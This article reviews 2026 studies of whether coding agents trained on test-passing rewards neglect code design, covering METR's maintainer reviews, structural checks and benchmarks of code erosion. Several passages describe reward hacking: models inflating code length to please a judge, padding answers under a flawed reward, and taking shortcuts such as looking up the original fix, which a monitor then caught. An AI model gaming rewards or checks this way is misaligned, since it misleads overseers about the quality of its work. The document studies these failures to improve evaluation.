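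Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI agents. They prove that an optimised agent puts too little effort into qualities that its evaluation leaves out, and they call this a structural result that no training method can avoid. Their proof assumes that all the qualities compete for one fixed budget and that effort on one does nothing for another, so it starts from the case where work on one quality leaves less for the others. They acknowledge that an unmeasured quality can "free-ride" on a measured one, but say this reduces the loss without removing it, unless the two always go together.

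Good design takes extra steps in a task as short as the exporter, but it can make later tests easier to pass in a longer one. In Fowler's example of technical debt, cleaning up saved time overall only by the third feature. Tasks built from a single pull request, like those in SWE-bench, mostly end before that point, so design and test-passing tend to be substitutes in them. Longer tasks would help, but only with the parts of design that affect the agent's own later work. A misleading function name might hardly slow down the agent that wrote the function but still confuse the next person who reads it.

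### Why design is hard to measure

An employer who could measure design would pay for it as well. Design is hard to measure partly because its value depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. Suppose a drawing program has circles, squares and triangles, and can draw, resize and export each of them. One programmer gives each shape its own file, and another gives each command its own file. Adding a hexagon takes one new file in the first layout and edits to three files in the second. Adding a print command instead takes edits to three files in the first layout and one new file in the second. Which layout is better depends on whether users will ask for more shapes or more commands, and the source code doesn't contain that information.

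Quality also depends on a project's conventions. One project reports errors by raising exceptions, another by returning error codes, and the maintainers of each would reject a patch in the other's style. A metric could compare a patch with the surrounding code, but old files often follow conventions that the maintainers have since dropped.

Experts can't simply write down what they want either. *The Verification Horizon* observes that people often can't state all their expectations until a counterexample exposes a gap. For example, a maintainer may ask for short functions, then see one calculation split into twelve pieces and realize that this isn't what they wanted.

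College admissions offer an example from outside software. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2001 *Wall Street Journal* report that colleges were rejecting top applicants and accepting those likely to enrol, to look more selective and raise their ratings. Suppose a college has 10,000 applicants for 1,000 places. If half of the students it admits enrol, it must admit 2,000, or 20%. If it rejects strong applicants who will probably go elsewhere, and 80% of those it admits enrol, it needs to admit only 1,250, or 12.5%. A low admission rate was supposed to indicate a strong class, but the college lowered its rate by rejecting applicants it judged to be among the strongest.

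### Scalable, faithful and robust

The Qwen Team says any reward for coding agents must be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward takes little enough compute to be calculated for every attempt in training. A faithful reward reflects what the user wants, and a robust one stays faithful when a stronger model optimises against it.

In the team's view, the usual options each meet two of the three. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A judge model is scalable and can consider much more, including structure, but a model in training can learn what it scores highly. When the team used judges given only source code and screenshots of web pages, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. Expert review is faithful and robust, but no group of experts could read every attempt.

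This is a useful guide, but it is not guaranteed to hold. A judge's faithfulness, for instance, has to be measured case by case, as the team did with its own judge of task quality.

### Can a fixed reward stay effective?

The Qwen Team draws a stronger conclusion from its experiments, that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". If so, developers would have to keep rebuilding the reward as the model improves.

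The team's best evidence comes from training with tests alone and then with a monitor added. The monitor read the commands in each attempt and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original pull request. Periodically, a reviewing model searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while the share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut fell sharply late in training. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the monitor cut the share of tasks solved with a flagged shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6% and raised the share solved without one from 40.2% to 60.5%.

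These results are stronger evidence for monitoring than for constant rebuilding, because the team did not report a run in which the monitor's list stayed fixed. The monitor also decided which passes counted as clean, so any trick it missed would have counted as honest work. The team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, but the theorem it cites, by Skalse and colleagues, shows only that reward hacking is possible.

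Formal verification poses the hardest challenge to the claim. A formal verifier is a program that checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification on every possible run. Its rules can stay the same as models improve, because even a more capable model can't get a false proof accepted. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains a model with such a verifier. The model submits code and a proof, sees which steps the verifier could not confirm, and tries again. The training environment computes the reward from information that the model can't fabricate. The tasks include 782 in which the model must restore a missing proof and 750 in which it must also write the code. Wang and Huang exempt formal verification from their result because, they argue, it could in principle evaluate every quality that matters.

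A verifier can only check what the specification contains. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model earned full reward for very short programs that did not do the intended work. Some specifications were too weak to describe the task. In other cases, the files already contained a helper function that met the specification, and the model called it. The verifier made no errors, so the remedy was to filter out the bad specifications and leave the verifier unchanged.

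The Qwen Team's claim is therefore too broad. A fixed reward can stay accurate for a goal that is completely specified. Design quality has not yet been specified that fully, and a valid proof could show that both exporters produce correct output. An engineer could add structural rules to the specification, such as a ban on pricing code in the email module, but would first have to know and state the project's conventions.

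A fixed reward may also work well enough without being exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task where they could calculate the true reward. A model had to cite the facts that led an access-control policy to allow or block a request. The policy covered only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could work out exactly which facts mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against several flawed ones.

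The model's explanations had a true score of 0.731 before training. Training with the exact reward raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. One flawed reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, but not whether any were irrelevant. The model trained with it learned to pad its answers, in one case citing eight facts where three would do. By the end, its score under the flawed reward was 0.940, while its true score had fallen to 0.667.

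Other flawed rewards did little or no harm. Training with an outdated copy of the policy, which lacked one rule, ended at 0.875 and 0.840, and training with a judge model ended at 0.865. These rewards often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. GRPO-style training depends mostly on this ranking because it compares attempts within a group.

A reward that checked only the final decision, as tests check only behaviour, was no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad. It gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps. For design quality, this suggests that a proxy needs to rank the patches an agent actually writes in roughly the right order. That is a much weaker requirement than Skalse and colleagues' condition, which covers all possible policies.

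The experiment used small models and one narrow task, and when the researchers repeated it on other set-ups, the padding reward did less than half as much damage. The results also give some support to the Qwen Team's worry. When the researchers gave a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preparation before training, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the padding reward, relative to the exact reward, grew from a negligible 0.017 to 0.087. This evidence is thin, because a Qwen model with a stronger start showed no such increase. Still, it means that a proxy that looks harmless on a weak model needs checking again on a better one.

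## What reviewers find in patches that pass

Test-based rewards would do little harm to design if maintainers were happy to merge most of the patches that pass. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has run two reviews of such patches, first with its own staff and then with maintainers.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The agent worked without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

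They looked for five kinds of failure: faulty core behaviour, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors, and other quality problems such as verbose or brittle code. All 15 patches had at least three of the five. Only four had passed the project's tests. Of those, one still had faulty core behaviour, two had other quality problems, three had formatting errors, three lacked proper documentation, and none included adequate tests of its own. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four mergeable.

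One patch added a function that cuts a string by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one. The function passed all 26 of the human developer's test cases. But the agent had written its own code to find and count the characters, even though the project already had a function that counted them. It had also added unnecessary type checks.

Four passing patches are too few to give a reliable percentage. Both projects also require unusually thorough tests and documentation, and METR's staff were guessing what the maintainers would say.

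### A blinded review by maintainers

In a larger study that March, METR (2026) put the question to four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

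METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state before the original fix. The maintainers reviewed it as they would any pull request and either accepted it or asked for changes. They gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

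The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, which matters because some maintainers reject code for seeming artificial. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) collected maintainers' reasons for closing pull requests or labelling them as slop, which ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". METR concedes that its reviewers may sometimes have guessed the source from an agent's style, or remembered a fix that their project had merged.

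METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of them, yet the reviewers accepted only about 68%. On average, the reviewers rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over minor problems.

### The gap before and after adjustment

If maintainers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects once merged, we shouldn't expect even a perfect agent to score 100% with them. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, the share of the human patches that the maintainers accepted. A model whose patches they would merge on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 34% / 0.68 = 50%. METR doesn't adjust the test scores, because all the human patches pass the tests.

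Before the adjustment, test scores averaged 34.9 percentage points higher than merge rates. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 22.7%, which the adjustment raises to 33.4%.

METR says that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. These averages give a slightly lower share, 42%. The unadjusted share is 61%. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) similarly puts it between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

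The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual formula for a proportion, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it remains sizeable across that range. METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty.

Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good style "comes down to the maintainer's opinion". The adjustment addresses this objection to the extent that differences of opinion affect human and AI patches equally, which they may not. The human patches had already been through their projects' review, where the developers could fix whatever a maintainer disliked, but the agents had no chance to revise theirs. Some of the adjusted gap may be due to that difference.

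METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI found faulty tests far more often in its audit, although it looked only at tasks that models tended to fail. If more valid patches fail the tests than METR's check suggests, the real gap is smaller.

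The gap also varied widely between projects. METR measured 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its large gap could come from the project's standards or from one strict maintainer.

### How much of the gap is about design

The maintainers could reject a patch for not resolving the issue, for breaking other code, or for poor quality. Only the last reason concerns design, and it also covers things like formatting and wordiness. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. The 24-point gap is therefore too large an estimate of what tests miss about design.

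The mix of reasons for failure differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many failures moved from the tests to code quality, meaning that the patches worked but the maintainers disliked how they were written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

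*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) also shows that patches can pass their tests and still be wrong. The researchers inspected 60 patches for the web framework Django that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter set. They judged eight of them correct. In seven cases the stricter test had required a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. The other 52 had a fault that the original tests had missed. Because the researchers chose patches that had failed the stricter tests, the figures don't measure how common such patches are.

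Better tests could catch faults like these, but not the quality problems.

### Is the gap growing?

If training on tests improves behaviour faster than design, test scores should rise faster than merge rates. METR's data are weak evidence of this. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

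The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. If METR counts only models that were the best available at release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In Sphinx and pytest, test scores rose more than 20 points a year faster than merge rates, while in scikit-learn merge rates rose faster. With only five models, one weak result can change the slope considerably.

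METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate, and it is more confident that the difference is large than it is in the exact figures. It draws no conclusion from these horizons about how the difference is changing.

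*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to study the trend. It tested two pairs of models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 108 tasks and the later Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 133. DeepSeek R1 resolved 79 and the later DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 133. The study then compared the patches on tasks that both models in a pair had resolved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek.

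The researchers used CodeQL, which searches for known faulty patterns, and CodeScene, which scores how healthy a file's code is. Neither tool showed a significant difference between the earlier and later models after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. For most tasks, the two models' patches had the same net effect on the number of CodeQL findings. Quality may not have changed between the models, but the patches are short, and CodeQL may also be missing differences that a maintainer would notice.

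At least one maintainer has seen a large improvement in AI fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library. He writes that over the past year, AI fixes have gone from flatly wrong or superficial to roughly right. He is mainly judging whether the fixes address the real problem, which is closer to correctness than to design.

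### One attempt, without feedback

The agents in METR's study had a single attempt at each task. Human contributors usually revise their work after getting comments, and agents in daily use can do the same. The maintainers had to review the patches without the automated tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. The patches addressed old issues, and all of them came from one agent set-up run by the research group Epoch AI. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and labs have since released several stronger ones.

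METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining quality problems, though it did not test this, and it does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. The data-table experiment by Ma and colleagues gives mixed support for better prompting, since a warning in the instructions worked better on Claude than on GPT.

If prompting turns out to work, then the models can already produce better designs but don't by default. That would be consistent with a reward that scores all passing designs equally. Users would also have to spell out their project's conventions each time, including the ones they have never written down.

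### Pairing tests with structural checks

Maintainers' time is scarce, and they can disagree about the same patch. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate part of the review in *Needle in the Repo*. They wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a change request that an agent can meet either cleanly or with a tempting shortcut. Hidden functional tests check what the program does, and a hidden structural check looks for signs of the shortcut in the code. The agent must pass both.

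Each task targets one of nine pressures that tend to damage a codebase as it changes. The last column of the table gives the share of attempts that passed both kinds of check.

| Pressure | What a good change does | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change locality | Keeps a small change in one place | 3 | 48% |
| Reuse | Uses the code that the project already has | 3 | 32% |
| Responsibility | Keeps separate jobs in separate parts | 2 | 15% |
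| Extension | Adds behaviour without special cases in central code | 2 | 41% |
| Interfaces | Keeps interfaces narrow and implementations interchangeable | 2 | 26% |
| Dependencies | Avoids needless links between modules | 2 | 4% |
| Testability | Lets a test control the clock and random numbers | 3 | 45% |
| State | Gives changing data one clear owner | 2 | 59% |
| Side effects | Keeps logging and file access out of core logic | 2 | 48% |

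The simplest task concerns change locality. A project has a function that adds two numbers, and over three steps the agent must make it work for four numeric types. Most of the systems wrote a separate copy for each type, which C++ programmers call overloading:

```cpp
int   add(int x, int y)     { return x + y; }
float add(float x, float y) { return x + y; }
// and two more copies, for double and long long
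```

The structural check wants a template, a single definition from which the compiler produces a version for whatever type the caller uses:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions return the right sums and pass the functional tests. Supporting a fifth type requires another copy in the first version but no change to the second. An agent also tends to keep its early design, because if it started with copies in the first step, it can keep adding them in the next two.

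Zhu and colleagues tested 23 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Some worked as agents that could look around the project, while others received the task and its context directly and replied with edited files. Nine models took part in both ways:

| Model | Tasks passed as an agent (of 21) | Tasks passed directly (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 6 |
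| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 6 |

Eight of the nine did better as agents. Each configuration had only one try at each task, so a difference of a task or two between models may be luck. All configurations did much worse on tasks with several successive changes, passing 21% of them compared with 54% of single-change tasks.

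These pass rates make the models' design look worse than it was, because an attempt also fails if the program doesn't work. Of the 483 attempts, 244 failed the functional tests or did not compile, partly because Zhu and colleagues did not let even the agents compile or run anything, which a coding agent can normally do. After reading the failed attempts, the researchers cited both dependency tasks as examples of a model starting a refactoring in the right direction but not carrying it through the whole project. Such attempts often failed to compile or failed both checks, so the 4% pass rate does not mean that the other 96% of attempts were working code with poor dependencies.

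The share of working programs that failed the structural check is a better measure of what tests miss. Of the 239 attempts that passed the functional tests, 64 (27%) failed this check. In one task, for example, a function was supposed only to hand data from one module to the next, but many systems made it validate the data too, which was the receiving module's job.

### Can a structural check reject a legitimate design?

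A reasonable engineer might prefer the rejected version of the `add` function, which has four type-specific copies instead of one template. The template accepts any type that supports `+`, so if a caller passes two strings by mistake, it joins them. The four copies accept only numbers, take up four lines, and contain no logic that could become inconsistent. An engineer who expects no fifth type could defend them, but the check fails any solution with more than one type-specific copy.

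Other checks depend on the exact text of the code. One task asks for a new way to enter search filters, and the agent is supposed to pass the input to the project's existing validation code. The check looks for `std::isdigit`, a standard function that tests whether a character is a digit, as a sign that the agent has written a second validator. A solution that used `std::isdigit` harmlessly, say to find where a word ends, would also match. None of the 23 configurations passed this task, though that count includes functional failures.

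In another task, the agent must give a sorting step a narrow view of some data instead of the whole object, and the check searches for type names such as `SortView`. Zhu and colleagues reply that these names follow the pattern of the existing code, so the check measures whether the agent follows the project's structure rather than a naming preference. An agent that built the right structure under an unexpected name could still fail, as can happen with the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified.

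Zhu and colleagues tested each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it distinguished them. This shows that the checks recognise the designs the researchers had in mind, but other engineers might think of good designs that the checks reject, so the 27% could be too high. It could also be too low, because each check mainly detects one kind of fault, and code with a different fault passes.

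Taking the rules from real reviews makes a check less dependent on its author's preferences. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns each constraint that maintainers raised when reviewing patches into a test, and scores these tests separately from the functional ones. Many repairs that worked still broke a maintainer's constraint. These tests can also be too narrow, but each is based on something a maintainer cared about.

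### A close reading of one feature

Percentages give little idea of what a reviewer objects to in the code. *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) examines one feature in detail. Doernenburg, a software engineer, asked an agent to extend CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automated builds have succeeded. It could already read results from the code-hosting service GitHub, and he wanted it to support GitLab, a similar service. He first tried this in the summer of 2025 with the coding tool Windsurf and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

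In the first attempt, the problem began with the access token, a string that works like a password. The application needs one for private projects but not for public ones. In the programming language Swift, a question mark after a type means the value may be missing, and CCMenu's GitHub code marked its tokens this way. The agent left the question mark out of its GitLab functions, so they always required a token. This caused no error until a later step, when the agent wrote code that might not have a token to pass, and that code would not compile.

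Doernenburg pasted the error message back to the agent. Its fix was to supply an empty string wherever the token was missing. The better fix was to restore the question mark:

```swift
// The agent's fix, needed at every call
GitLabAPI.requestForGroupProjects(group: name, token: apiToken ?? "")

// The better fix, made once where the function is declared
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest
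```

The application runs with either fix, but with the agent's, a missing token is an empty string in the GitLab functions and a missing value everywhere else. A developer who later writes a check for missing tokens has to know about both, and the compiler will no longer help, because an empty string is a valid string.

Doernenburg found other faults of this sort. The agent tried to add a cache that the application didn't need. It wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab. It also built web addresses from scratch in several places, although the project had functions for this, and some of its copies left out a setting that developers relied on to point the application at a different server for testing. This last fault is a failure of reuse, one of the nine pressures in *Needle in the Repo*.

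In each case the feature worked, and it took an experienced developer to see the problem. Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote, and a single feature in a single application can't show how often such faults occur. In his two attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed less prompting and wrote better code than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He still would not call the code high quality, but the improvement was enough for him to start using Claude Code regularly.

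## What happens when later work builds on agent-written code

A maintainer who rejects a working patch because of its design expects the patch to make later changes harder. Four studies from 2026 test this expectation in different ways, all by having a coding agent make the later changes. They therefore measure how much poor design hinders an agent, which may differ from how much it hinders a person.

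### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that grow in stages. Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints, for 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent starts with an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code. It never sees the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

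In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic into the core of the program has to rework it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, whereas starting with a general interface for languages would let it add each new one separately.

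The researchers track the state of the code with two static metrics. The first, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity (CC) with its length:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose the search tool has four functions:

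| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_rules` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| `read_file` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `print_match` | 2 | 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |

Only `find_matches` is above the cutoff, so erosion is 96 / 120 = 0.8. Because of the cutoff, a small change to the code can change the metric sharply. If an agent splits `find_matches` into two pieces with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion drops to 0, even if the split is arbitrary and makes the code no clearer.

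The second metric, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code / all lines

The researchers wrote 137 rules that flag wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list for no reason. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged or duplicated, and a line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 20 of the duplicated lines are also flagged, its verbosity is (60 + 40 − 20) / 200 = 0.4.

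None of the 15 models tested solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed both the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed the new tests at 28.1% of them. So at almost half of the checkpoints where its new features worked, its program failed at least one earlier test.

The code also got worse by both metrics. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool whose `main` function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version parsed the command-line options with a standard Python library, but the last used a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

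### Comparison with human projects

To find out whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics for 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which they could measure a trend. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, not far below the agents' 75.5%.

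The agents' code also declined faster. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 per sampled commit (a saved set of changes) in the human projects. A checkpoint adds a group of features, while a commit may change a single line, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The programs also differed, since the agents wrote new command-line tools and web services and the human sample included mature scientific libraries.

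A well-run project can also score high on erosion or verbosity. Scikit-learn, one of the strictly reviewed projects in METR's study, has an erosion of 0.41, above the human average. Hugging Face's transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

Erosion barely predicts trouble at the next checkpoint, which limits how much it matters. Its correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate is practically zero (−0.018). Its correlation with cost is 0.167, so agents spend slightly more when they work on eroded code. The number of lines predicts both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to length did not alter these conclusions.

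### Can instructions stop the decline?

The researchers also tried two prompts that ask for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, long chains of "if" and "else", and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt tells it to plan before coding and refactor at the end. The table compares the basic prompt with the anti-slop prompt for three OpenAI models, with quality scores averaged over all checkpoints.

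| Model | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 |

The paper's abstract understates how much guidance reduces erosion. It says that guidance lowers initial erosion and verbosity by "up to a third", but the results section gives maximum reductions of 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity. The averages in the table fit the abstract's figure for verbosity, but erosion fell by 34% to 58%.

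Both prompts helped mostly by making the code better at the start. It still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, at about the same rate as without the prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that was better at the last checkpoint than at the first.

The prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and GPT-5.5 with the anti-slop prompt fully solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. If eroded code were the main reason agents fail later checkpoints, halving the erosion should have helped. But the extra instructions may have distracted the agent from the specification, so the result doesn't prove that tidiness is useless. The anti-slop prompt also bans several of the things the metrics count, so the scores may have improved more than the design did.

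Newer models have made little progress on either solving checkpoints or limiting erosion. The best full-solve rate on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting. That run had an erosion score of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for GPT-5.5 and 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1. More effort helped Claude Opus 5.5 write less eroded code, lowering its score from 0.70 at medium to 0.50 at the highest setting tested. But the higher-effort run cost about four times as much and fully solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard's verbosity scores are harder to interpret because they are lower than the shares of flagged lines they are supposed to include.

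SlopCodeBench shows how agents' code changes over several rounds of work, but it can't separate the effect of bad code from the effect of harder tasks. Later rounds have more requirements, so an agent might fail them even with a perfect codebase. Separating the two effects requires giving the same agent the same task on two versions of the code.

### Swapping the author of the first step

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a method called CodeThread to make this comparison. It turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps:

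1. The researchers take the codebase as it was before the original fix and delete the bodies of the functions that the fix will involve. They keep each function's name and inputs. An agent then writes new bodies from a detailed description.
2. The agent tries to resolve the original issue twice, once on the code with its own new functions and once on the untouched human code.

The agent's functions must pass the tests that the human versions passed and must not already resolve the issue. The second step uses the same model, issue and tests for both versions, so any consistent difference comes from who wrote the functions.

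The researchers ran four models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, two related benchmarks and FeatBench, a set of feature requests. The table shows how many percentage points the share of issues solved changes when the agent works on its own functions instead of human-written ones. It covers the tasks that all four models could attempt. The task counts for the three SWE-bench sets are inferred from the reported percentages.

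| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The most extreme differences are weak evidence, because Claude's gain of 6.2 percentage points on FeatBench and every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual each reflect a single task. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where the tasks involve more files. Across all the attempts in the table, agents' solve rate was about 5.5 percentage points lower on agent-written functions.

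In the full data, an agent resolved the issue on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 64.3% of these, the agent succeeded on the human version. Agents' results vary from run to run, so some of these cases would have occurred even with identical code, but chance alone would split them about evenly.

### What explains the gap

Patel and colleagues found no clear evidence that the agents' functions were harder to build on because they were complex or wordy. For 405 of the split cases, they compared the agent and human versions of the first-step code on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity (which counts nesting more heavily), Halstead volume (which counts operators and the values they act on) and lines of code. They used logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds that the human version won. All four odds ratios were between 0.92 and 1.03, where 1 means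 no difference, and none was statistically significant.

Changes to how a function treats bad input did better, with an odds ratio of 1.83. Suppose the shop from the shipping example looks up its fee by country:

```python
fee = FEES[country]          # human version: an unknown country causes an error
fee = FEES.get(country, 0)   # agent version: an unknown country ships free
```

Both lines return the same fee for every country in the table, so both pass tests that use only those countries. A later issue requires the checkout page to show a message when the shop can't deliver to a country. The human-written line raises an error for a country missing from the table, so an agent can catch it and show the message. The agent-written line raises no error, so the same fix does nothing. Static metrics are nearly the same for the two lines.

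This factor leaves most of the gap unexplained. A judge model labelled the differences in input and error handling, and a human check agreed with it on 48 of 50 labels. A judge then looked at 262 cases in which the human version won and the agent's functions differed from the human ones in more than style. It traced the failed test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%), while in 74.4% the failure seemed unrelated. The regression as a whole also predicts only weakly which version wins.

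CodeThread provides little evidence about larger design decisions because it leaves few for the agent to make. It fixes the function names, their inputs and the files they belong in, and the description can also list the steps to implement. The agent can't put a pricing rule in the email module or build one long exporter instead of three short ones. The weak results for static metrics therefore apply to how agents write individual functions and may not extend to how they organise a program.

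### When the earlier tests still pass

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents make changes as they normally would and followed the results for longer. They assembled 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects, and each task has its own hidden tests. They applied the developers' own patches in order and confirmed that earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that a later patch had deliberately made obsolete.

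An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' patches for the earlier tasks and once from code that contains its own patches. The study covers five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

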